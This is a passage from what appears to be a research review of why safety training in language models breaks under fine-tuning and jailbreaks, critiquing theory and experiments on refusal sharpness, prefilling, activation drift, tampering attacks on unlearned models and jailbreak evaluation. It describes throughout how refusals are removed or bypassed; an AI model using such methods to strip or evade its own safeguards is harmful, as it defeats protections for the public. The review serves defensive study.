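In the corollary that combines the theorems, the damage grows with λγ²t⁴. This counts the sharpness of the refusals twice, because γ already contains F. In the example, the refusal loss has curvature 100, so γ = √100 × 0.2 = 2, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the 0.5t⁴ found above without λ. Doubling the curvature of the refusal loss would therefore double the damage, not quadruple it as the corollary's formula implies. The proof in the appendix also ends with γ²t⁴ and no λ. The extra λ would be correct only if γ were defined without F.

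The bound also takes time to become useful. Because of the term −εt, it stays at or below zero until t = 2√λmax × ε/γ, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of F. This formula appears in the appendix. The main text omits the factor √λmax and gives 2ε/γ, which is generally too early. For instance, if 0.05s is added to the fine-tuning loss in the example, training first pushes s below zero, and s returns to its starting value at t = 0.5, when the refusals are undamaged. The appendix formula gives this same time, while the main text's formula gives 0.05.

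A more serious gap is the error term in the damage theorem. The distance moved grows in proportion to t, so the error grows with t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (ten times as large at t = 0.1), so the proof does not establish the fourth-power law in early training, where the law is supposed to apply.

The t⁴ scaling may still be right in the ideal case where the initial movement has no effect on refusals. The model's output probabilities then change in proportion to t², and the KL divergence from the original model grows with the square of that change. But the t² change comes from both the bending of the path and the outputs' nonlinear response to the initial movement, and that response could partly cancel the damage from the bending.

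Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but this could be true only where all three parts of the condition hold. They did not measure γ for any model or dataset, and they describe the second-order analysis as computationally prohibitive, but γ does not require the whole Hessian. A researcher could take one small step along the fine-tuning gradient, compute the gradient again and divide the change by the step size, which gives (∇g)g. Averaging the squared inner products of this vector with the gradients of a hundred safe answers would estimate γ². This would take roughly as much compute as calculating those hundred gradients.

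### What the overlap score predicted

The experiments instead tested whether damage is greater when fine-tuning moves the weights in sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They updated either all the weights or only LoRA additions. For each weight matrix they calculated

overlap score = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where ΔW is the change in the weights, written as one long vector. Both ΔW and F were first compressed to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

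| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
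| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful answers and the two kinds of bad advice than for the harmless datasets, but it did not distinguish the specially chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score did not reliably track harmfulness in either model, even though Llama's LoRA runs had the widest range of outcomes in the table. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions in the weights that the original Fisher matrix misses, but they did not test this.

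The table also contradicts their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Llama's score was 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or math, compared with 1.11 before. But training on math can increase harmfulness, since it raised Qwen's score to more than 3.4 with either method.

The score depends on ΔW, which is known only after fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk using only the fine-tuning data and the Fisher matrix. By then, an evaluator can test the model directly with harmful requests. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset that moved the weights further would score higher even if the direction of its update were no worse. Showing that direction matters would require comparing updates of equal size.

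The test is even less informative about bending. A high score means that the weights ended up in sensitive directions, but it doesn't show whether the path curved towards them or pointed there from the first step. Training on openly harmful data probably moves the weights in those directions from the start, and Springer and colleagues note that damage in that case grows with t² instead of t⁴. They did not measure how damage grew over time in any run.

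Their evidence that refusals depend on few directions is also weaker than it looks. They built each compressed Fisher matrix from gradients on 100 safe answers. With one gradient per answer, such a matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, no matter how many directions refusals depend on.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A simpler explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. The model learns to start with words like "I can't", which a refusal naturally follows. If fine-tuning makes the model start with "Sure" instead, little else stops it from giving the harmful answer.

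This fits the ten non-toxic examples, which taught the models to open by agreeing. It also fits prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first few tokens of the model's answer without changing the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 1.4% of plain AdvBench requests, but to 47.4% when the answer began with four tokens that weren't a refusal.

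*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety lasts longer when a model is taught to turn back in the middle of a harmful answer, as it should if the first few tokens are the weak point. The paper compared this "deep" training with ordinary training on three base models, using three styles of safe answer. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions, the deeply trained model gave more harmful answers than the ordinary one in eight of the nine comparisons. For Llama-3-8B trained with fixed refusals, the rates were 82.0% with deep training and 79.8% without it.

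Deep training often made the models less safe before the harmless fine-tuning, so they had less safety to lose. At that stage, the deep-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 77.4% of requests, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary version. The cleanest comparison is Mistral with fixed refusals, where the deep-trained model started out safer, with 15.7% harmful answers against 23.9%. Fine-tuning almost erased that advantage, raising the rates to 85.2% and 86.5%. Deep training may have failed to teach these models the skill, so the results are stronger evidence against deep training as a remedy than against the diagnosis behind it.

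### Drift in the model's activations

In the original model, Asif and Amiri found a "refusal cone", a small set of directions in activation space that make the model refuse. They then tracked the activations of harmful prompts during fine-tuning. The table shows some of their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B. Alignment is the share of an activation's length that lies in the original cone's directions. Interference is the same share, computed for the change that the new task makes to the activation.

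| Checkpoint | Alignment | Interference | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 41% |

Attack success rose by 4 percentage points in the first 100 steps and by 10 in the first 200. Under a fourth-power law, the rise after 200 steps would have been 64 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because attack success is not the loss in the theorem and the law is meant for early training.

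The interference column shows that, at least in activation space, fine-tuning pushed on the refusal directions from the start, without first having to turn towards them. The cone has four directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so a random change would have about √(4/4,096), or 3%, of its length in the space they span. The measured share at the start was 12%.

The correlation between drift and attack success does not show that drift is the cause, but Asif and Amiri also intervened. Their method, RefusalGuard, keeps the original weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations. It adds a penalty for the part of each edit that lies in the refusal directions:

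penalty = strength × ‖(part of the edit in the refusal directions)‖²

Attack success was 41% with no penalty, 27% at a penalty strength of 0.01, 12% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, while a score for general usefulness fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, attack success on Llama was at most 2% across the three test sets, compared with about 70% for LoRA. The penalty restricts only a few of the available directions, so it is unlikely to work just by making the edits smaller.

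Those few directions may contain more than refusal, however. An alignment of 0.91 means four directions account for 83% of the squared length of a typical harmful prompt's activation, which seems too much for refusal alone. The method also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could do so, but an attacker with the weights would just use LoRA.

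Drift and sharpness are compatible explanations. If refusals depend on a few activation directions, the weights that feed into those directions will be unusually sensitive. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for a layer with d inputs and d outputs. If the refusal loss depends on only r directions in the layer's output, at most rd of the Fisher matrix's d² eigenvalues are nonzero. For r = 4 and d = 4,096, that is about 0.1%. Drift therefore describes how the damage appears inside the model, but not how much curvature contributed to it.

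### Could gentler training avoid the damage?

Fine-tuning may also remove refusals because of poor training settings. A high learning rate can move the weights much further than the new task requires, and the model then forgets other things it learned, including how to refuse. On this view, refusals are no more fragile than any other skill, and with a lower learning rate the model would learn the same task without losing them.

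Training settings affect how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a higher learning rate moved the weights more than 12 times as far. Springer and colleagues used a learning rate twice as high for Qwen as for Llama, and Qwen lost more of its safety on all three harmless datasets. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that the learning rate was responsible. Qi and colleagues did not pick unusually harsh settings. They used Meta's official recipe for Llama 2, and OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes through the data.

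Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would help distinguish this explanation from the bending path. The theorems of Springer and colleagues describe training with infinitely small steps, where only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps matters, so they predict equal damage in both runs. If large steps are the problem, the model trained with smaller steps should keep more of its refusals. Researchers would have to compare the models at equal performance on the new task, since one might keep more refusals only because it learned less. Poor settings alone are unlikely to explain why training on harmful datasets removes refusals, because a model can't learn to answer harmful requests well while still refusing them.

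### What survives fine-tuning

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning leaves the safety behavior largely intact but makes it less influential. Across 330 harmful texts, the correlation between the loss before and after fine-tuning was above 0.99 for four of six models and at least 0.77 for the other two, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary instructions. The paper also measured the shape of the loss surface for Llama 3 8B by changing the model's weights slightly in two directions. Fine-tuning changed that shape by 1.5% for harmful texts and 20.4% for ordinary ones.

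These measurements do not show that refusals survived. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the harmful text, so a low loss does not indicate refusal. The correlation is also unaffected by a change that shifts the loss equally on every text. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by 5, the correlation would be 1, but each answer would have become about 148 (e⁵) times as probable.

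The restoration experiment is more informative. The method makes harmful text less probable while trying to protect the new task. Its update is

Δθ = H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on harmful text)

where H is, in theory, the Hessian of the loss on the task data. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the update large where the task loss is flat and small where it is sharp. Suppose two directions raise the loss on harmful text equally fast, but the task loss has a curvature of 1 along one and 100 along the other. The update then moves 100 times as far along the flatter direction. In practice, the method estimates H only for the LoRA weights, from a short history of how the gradient changes between steps on both task data and harmful text. Three rounds of updates are enough.

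Harmless fine-tuning had raised Llama-3.1 8B's harmful response rate from 1.4% to 25.5%. Restoration lowered it to 3.0%, with almost no change in performance on the fine-tuning task. Restoration also lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's rate from 24.7% to 1.5%. The estimate of H mixes the curvature of the task loss with that of the loss on harmful text. Neither is a refusal loss, so the result does not show that the refusals themselves were sharp.

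The repair was also incomplete. It undid 93% of the damage to Llama on plain requests, but only about half when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of the answer. In that case, attack success was 47.4% for the original model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. This is consistent with refusal at the start of an answer being easy to lose and relearn, and stopping partway through being harder to recover.

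The method trains against harmful text, so it may restore safety behavior quickly by teaching the model to avoid such text again. Quick restoration therefore doesn't prove that the old behavior survived fine-tuning. If the weights of a refusing model and a compliant one are close together, a short update can turn either into the other.

### Refusals as an outlier

Zhang and colleagues trace the fragility to the wording of the refusals that developers train models to give. Safety-trained models give varied answers to ordinary questions but nearly the same refusal to very different harmful requests. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues call such a refusal an outlier, meaning that the original model assigns it a low probability and that it hardly depends on the request.

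In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal in about 100 steps, just as fast as it learned to answer every harmful request with an unrelated sentence. They also compared the output-layer gradients produced by different answers to the same four harmful prompts. The gradient had a length of 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and 7.3 for natural answers that explained what was wrong with each request. The large gradients mean that the loss was steep before the model learned the refusal, but they don't measure how sharply the loss curves afterwards.

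Zhang and colleagues then trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, using either fixed refusals or natural answers as the safe responses to the harmful ones. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The last column gives the share of safe answers after this fine-tuning divided by the share before it.

| Model | Safe response | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safety kept |
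|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Every model ended up safer with natural answers than with fixed refusals. For Qwen, this was mostly because the model started out safer. Its harmful rate then rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 for fixed refusals. Natural answers had the clearest advantage in preserving safety for Llama. This advantage also held when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on math problems instead, which cut the refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural answers.

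Math training therefore removed about half the refusals even with the better method, so stereotyped wording can be only part of the cause. The natural answers used for Llama also averaged 117 words, which gave the model many more tokens to learn from than a one-line refusal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and probability under the original model. More probable safe answers tended to persist longer within each of the three setups, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.28 across all the setups together.

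### Sharp, or just close to a compliant model?

A model may lose its refusals quickly because its refusal loss is sharp, or because only a small change is needed to make it comply. The breaking distance √(2m/c) is short in both cases, and a slope towards compliance shortens it further. Most of the findings above fit either explanation.

For example, Springer and colleagues say their fourth-power law explains sudden safety failures, but a margin that falls at a constant rate also produces them. If the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and fine-tuning lowers m by 2 every ten steps, the refusal rate changes as follows.

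| Steps | Margin | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 30 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 40 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 50 | −4 | 1.8% |

The model seems unaffected for ten steps and then loses most of its refusals within the next 30, even though the example has no curvature. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to record the margin throughout fine-tuning. A steady decline would indicate slope, and an accelerating one would indicate curvature.

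A high overlap score does not distinguish them either, because a model's answers are likely to change quickly in the direction of a nearby compliant model. RefusalGuard's success also fails to distinguish them, because blocking the route to a compliant model helps whether that route is curved or straight.

A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model until its refusals weaken, then return to the original weights and move them the same distance in the opposite direction. If the original model sits at a sharp peak of the refusal margin, the margin should fall in both directions, but if the model is just close to a compliant one, the margin should fall in the direction of fine-tuning and rise in the other. Some evidence already suggests that models are not at such a peak. Without a system prompt, Vicuna refused more requests at some nearby weights than at its own, and ranking weights by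 slope identified those that matter for refusals.

The speed of relearning also supports the closeness explanation. A base model needed only about 100 steps to learn a fixed refusal, and a few updates restored most of the refusals that fine-tuning had removed. High curvature in the refusal loss would explain why a model loses refusals easily, but not why it can recover them so quickly.

Sharpness could still improve predictions based on closeness alone. To test this, researchers would need to measure the refusal margin and the curvature along the first few fine-tuning updates, across many models and datasets, before any refusals are lost. If runs with equal margins and slopes but higher curvature lost refusals sooner, sharpness would have predictive value of its own. None of these studies made that comparison. The overlap score comes closest, but it did not work for LoRA, the more common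 way to fine-tune a large model.

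## Do models that are fragile to weight changes also fall to adversarial prompts?

Brief fine-tuning removes refusals, but most attackers can only send a model prompts. If the models that lose their safety training most easily were also the easiest to jailbreak, an evaluator could use a quick test on the weights to predict how well a model would resist prompt attacks that nobody has written yet. Checking this requires attacking the same models in both ways, as Che and colleagues did with 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget hazardous biology. They used eight forgetting methods, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one model that another group had released.

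### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Each attack had to work on every question at once. The original model answered 70% correctly, and guessing would score about 25%.

Five attacks changed the prompt: GCG, two other automated searches, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prefix. Two more searched for the most damaging shift of limited size to the embeddings or the activations, which is close to measuring worst-case sharpness. The other four changed the weights. One deleted 15% of them, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. Fine-tuning took a few dozen steps at most, while GCG ran the model thousands of times.

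The table shows the best checkpoint from each forgetting method. The last column covers attacks on embeddings, activations and weights, which Che and colleagues call tampering.

| Forgetting method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
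| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Most of these models resisted prompt attacks fairly well but barely resisted tampering. The ranking of models can also depend on the kind of attack. The best prompt attack raised the score of representation rerouting by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. For RMU, the increases were 8 and 31 points, so it was weaker than representation rerouting against prompts but stronger against tampering. TAR was the only method that withstood tampering, but its models often failed to write fluently.

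The knowledge came back quickly. A single training step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step could hardly have taught the models that much biology, so they must have kept most of the knowledge.

### Which tampering attacks tracked prompt attacks?

Across all 65 models, prompt attacks tended to work better on models that were also more vulnerable to embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia. The pruning and Wikipedia results are the most interesting because neither attack targets biology. If they still bring the knowledge back, it was probably hidden only superficially, and a prompt may be able to recover it too. This is the best evidence so far that models with fragile weights also tend to be vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

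Fine-tuning on biology papers was a less consistent predictor of how well prompt attacks would work. Che and colleagues instead used it as a cautious estimate of how well they could work. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, on 60 of the 65.

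These counts show that estimates from fine-tuning are rarely too low for prompt attacks, but not that they can be used to identify which models are more vulnerable to those attacks. A forecast that every model would recover all its knowledge would also almost never be too low. For representation rerouting, the estimate from tampering was 66%, while the best prompt attack reached 28%.

Che and colleagues also found that three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the attack results, accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks. They conclude that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. But the five prompt attacks nearly repeated a single test, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between them. The analysis also gave more influence to attacks with larger effects, mainly fine-tuning. A few components would therefore explain most of the variation even if prompt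 attacks and weight changes had little in common.

A more direct test was to predict the success of the best prompt attack on models made with an unlearning method that was not used to fit the predictions. When the predictions were based on the results of four prompt attacks, their correlation with the actual success was 0.77. When the four attacks could include tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83. Tampering results did not improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks.

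Some of this gain may come from having more predictors to choose from. Che and colleagues reported the best set of four in each case. With one prompt attack held out, the remaining five form 5 sets of four, and adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330. The best of 330 sets would probably look better than the best of 5 even if the tampering attacks added mostly noise.

### How far do the 65 models generalize?

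All the models came from one base model, and the eight checkpoints from each training run are successive stages of the same model. The number of independent cases is therefore closer to nine than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

Including checkpoints from different stages of training can also create a correlation. An early checkpoint may still answer 65% of the questions correctly, so no attack can raise its score much, while the score of a later one at 25% can rise much more. All the attacks would then seem to succeed on the same models. Che and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate this problem by giving more weight to models that had forgotten more while remaining useful.

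One of their checks shows how much the starting score can matter. They tried to predict performance on the UK institute's separate biology test after subtracting what each model's ordinary score predicted. Only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still had more than a weak correlation with the result.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that it comes from models trained to forget information, and it may not apply to models trained to refuse requests. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the five prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private attack that runs over several turns of conversation.

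Nine models are too few to settle the question. With nine independent cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5. The uncensored model could also distort the result, since it complied before any attack and attacks could barely raise its compliance.

None of these experiments measured curvature. Whether a fixed number of fine-tuning steps succeeds depends on the slope, the curvature and how much the model had to change before it answered. A strong correlation would show that weak models tend to be weak in several ways, but not that sharpness is the reason.

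*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measured curvature directly, but only within individual models. It took a direction in activation space that steers a model towards refusing, reversed it to produce compliance, and isolated the part along which behavior changed most sharply. This sharp part was the least effective jailbreak on its own. Llama-3.1-8B refused every request, and Qwen2.5-7B fully complied with only 2%. Removing the sharp part made the attack slightly stronger, raising the share of requests not refused from 68% to 80% on Qwen and from 33% to 40% on Llama. These gains could be partly due to chance, since the tests used only 50 requests for Qwen and 100 for Llama. Still, the sharpest directions were not the ones that led to compliance.

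### The same training recipe can fail on different prompts

Even a score that ranked models perfectly by vulnerability could not show which prompts would break each one. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 prompts and each fails on 30, but they share only 20 of those failures. A perfect vulnerability score would be 30% for both, even though 10 of the prompts break only the first model.

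Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how large such differences are. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion weights each, three for each of 25 pre-training datasets. The three models for a dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

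The table compares these rates, prompt by prompt, for different pairs of models. The correlations are corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| The pre-training seed | 0.811 |
| The pre-training seed and the dataset | 0.779 |

Changing the pre-training seed therefore had almost as much effect on which prompts worked as changing the dataset did. Two runs that reused one of the original seeds did not reproduce the original model's failures either. The average correlation among the three runs with that seed was 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in hardware computation grow during training.

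A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and many prompts work on most models. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded 93% as often on a model from another run. The differences between models matter more to an attacker who wants the single best attack. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs when only the safety-training seed changed, but in 27% when the pre-training seed changed.

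The dataset accounted for the largest share of the variation in overall failure rates, at about 49%, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 19% for the safety-training seed, although these shares have wide error ranges. A forecast based only on the training recipe would miss about half the variation. Sharpness is measured on the finished model, so it could in principle capture some of the rest. To predict particular jailbreaks, though, an evaluator would need a separate sharpness value for each prompt.

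Chang and colleagues used existing prompts that nobody had optimized against these models, which may be why nearly all of them kept working after a new round of safety training. Peng and colleagues found that prompts optimized on a model often fail after a small change to its weights. Differences between runs could therefore be larger for optimized attacks. It is not known whether these differences shrink in models with more than 1 billion weights.

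### Vulnerability also depends on the context

The success rate of attacks on a model can change even when its weights stay the same. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts and found attack success rates from 22.1% to 79.6%. A measure calculated from the weights alone would be identical in all 100 cases.

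*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found similar variation when the attack stayed fixed and only the model's context changed. The paper uses a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations just before the answer began, to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Each context's average position along the classifier's direction correlated at 0.94 with its attack success rate. The correlation is strong, but the attack was already in the prompt, so like the refusal margin under attack, this measure detects failure early rather than predicting it before an attack.

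### Predicting vulnerability without measuring sharpness

Helm and colleagues also tried to predict which of 79 models were most vulnerable without looking inside them. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask each model the same small set of questions and convert its answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. Place the models on a map on which those that answer alike are close together.
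3. Predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbors.

The full test had 2,622 prompts. Using the map with only 50 of them, Helm and colleagues identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, where guessing would give about 0.25 and a perfect score is 1. When they combined the map with the share of those 50 prompts that had worked, the score rose to 0.94.

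At that point the forecast relied mostly on the direct test, which had an average weight of 84%. Adding the map to the direct test reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with 5 prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Even harmless questions gave useful maps, so models that write alike often have similar failure rates, perhaps because they have similar training.

This is a demanding standard for sharpness to meet, because fifty yes-or-no results estimate a success rate with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points and require no access to the weights. But Helm and colleagues used fixed prompts, and a model that resists these may still fall to an attacker who adapts prompts to it. Sharpness would be most useful if it could predict those failures.

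The refusal margin is another alternative that takes little compute, but it is hard to compare across models. Li and Liu (2025) warn in *Logit-Gap Steering* that its scale depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it should be interpreted within one model. It also separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones imperfectly. In experiments by Park and colleagues, a signal based on the scores of compliance and refusal words leaned towards compliance in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks, but also in 49.7% of failed ones. An alarm that went off whenever the signal leaned towards compliance would have been wrong 45% of the time.

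### What counts as a successful attack?

Predicting attack success also requires measuring it reliably, but success rates vary a great deal with the scoring method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected answers had just translated the request back into English.

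The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. When Llama 2 was given each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without a jailbreak, at least one answer counted as a success for every request under the phrase search, for 50% under the language-model judge, and for about 42% under a manual check. An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with 100 plain requests, not one. In another test, changing the number of answers and separate searches allowed for two attacks turned a 32-point lead for one into a 50-point lead for the other.

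Automated judges can be wrong even when they check for harmful content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one popular judge had marked as harmful and asked people to rate them. The paper reports that people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. It also tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Attacks that generate thousands of candidate answers were especially likely to benefit from these errors, because they have more chances to produce an answer that the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

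The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This can change how models rank. Suppose a judge reports 60% success against one model and 50% against another, but its precision is 40% on the first and 70% on the second. The corrected rates are 24% and 35%, so the second model, which seemed safer, is more vulnerable. Chang and colleagues made a similar adjustment after checking their judge against human labels, which lowered their average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

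The choice of scoring method may affect rankings of models less than rankings of attacks. Across the 79 models that Helm and colleagues tested, success rates from a phrase search and from a language-model judge correlated at 0.86. But the two automated methods can make the same mistakes, so a study of sharpness would still need human labels for a sample of answers from every model.

### What would a direct test look like?

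No published study appears to measure the curvature of a refusal loss in many models and compare it with how often optimized attacks succeed. The models that Chang and colleagues released would be a good place to start, because they have the same architecture and safety training but different failure rates, and they come from 75 separate pre-training runs. With 75 independent cases, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.32, while with nine the correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the same chance of detection.

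The two versions of each run should count as one case, because their failures are almost the same. Researchers could also compare runs that used the same dataset, so that differences in data could not explain the result. They would later have to repeat the test on larger models, whose refusals may work differently.

Before running any attack, the researchers would record how often the model refuses each plain harmful request, its refusal margin, and the margin's slope and curvature. They should measure the margin as well as the log-probability of a refusal, because high confidence can flatten the log-probability. They should also adjust for the scale of the weights or embeddings and take measurements at several distances.

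The breaking-distance formula can be used to test whether curvature helps predict attack success. Without curvature, the formula reduces to the margin divided by the slope. Suppose two models each have a margin of 4 and a slope of 2, but the first has no curvature and the second has a curvature of 4. The formula without curvature predicts that both refusals break at a distance of 2, while the full formula predicts 2 for the first model and 1 for the second. If attacks succeed about equally often on such pairs, curvature has no predictive value beyond margin and slope.

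Researchers have to adapt the attacks to each model, using the same number of attempts and about the same amount of computation for each. At least one attack should use gradients and at least one should not, in case gradient masking makes the gradient-based attacks fail. Researchers should also try prompts optimized on other models, and report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts alongside the results of repeating the plain request.

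They should then fit the forecast on some models and test it on others, using datasets and attacks not used for fitting. They should check separately how well it ranks models and how well it ranks requests within a model. They should also compare it with a second forecast that uses the same amount of computing to try more harmful prompts.

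## Does training for flatness make safety harder to break?

Comparing existing models can't show that sharpness causes vulnerability, because the models differ in too many other ways. A better test is to train models using the same recipe, with and without a step that flattens a safety-related loss, and then attack both. Several groups have done something close to this, but most also changed other things.

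### How ShaPO flattens the safety neurons

ShaPO, the method in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, is the most direct attempt to flatten a refusal-related loss. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt:

preference margin = β × [log(P(safe)/P₀(safe)) − log(P(unsafe)/P₀(unsafe))]

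loss = −log σ(preference margin)

Here P is an answer's probability under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under a frozen reference model, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the model comes to favor the safe answer more than the reference model does. ShaPO adds three steps:

1. Freeze the model and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the activations in the last layer. The probe defines one direction in activation space.
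2. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its own fixed vector to the activations when it fires. Score every neuron by how strongly its vector lines up with the probe's direction, and keep the top 1%.
3. At every fifth training step, update the whole model with SAM, but restrict the uphill move to those neurons' weights.

The paper justifies this restriction with an experiment in which fewer than 0.5% of neurons, chosen by the probe's ranking, accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss. The same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. This fits the pruning experiments, in which a small share of the weights were responsible for most of the refusals.

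It is less clear that the probe detects refusal itself. In the paper, the probe's direction for Llama-3.2-3B translated back into tokens that were mostly swear words and terms such as "hypocrisy" and "immoral", so the probe may partly detect offensive language. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the tokens were unrelated fragments.

The paper also derives a distance within which weight changes should leave the model safe. This distance has the same form as the breaking distance √(2m/c), so cutting the curvature to a quarter would double it if the margin stayed the same. However, the proof uses the largest eigenvalue over all the weights, while ShaPO targets curvature only in the selected neurons, and fine-tuning can also change the other 99%.

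### Flatter, or just more confident?

The paper's main evidence about flatness comes from comparing four versions of Llama-3-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1-mini chose the model's answer over the dataset's safe answer.

| Version | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.2 | 42.8% |
| DPO | 15.0 | 69.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 82.5% |
| ShaPO | 6.2 | 85.5% |

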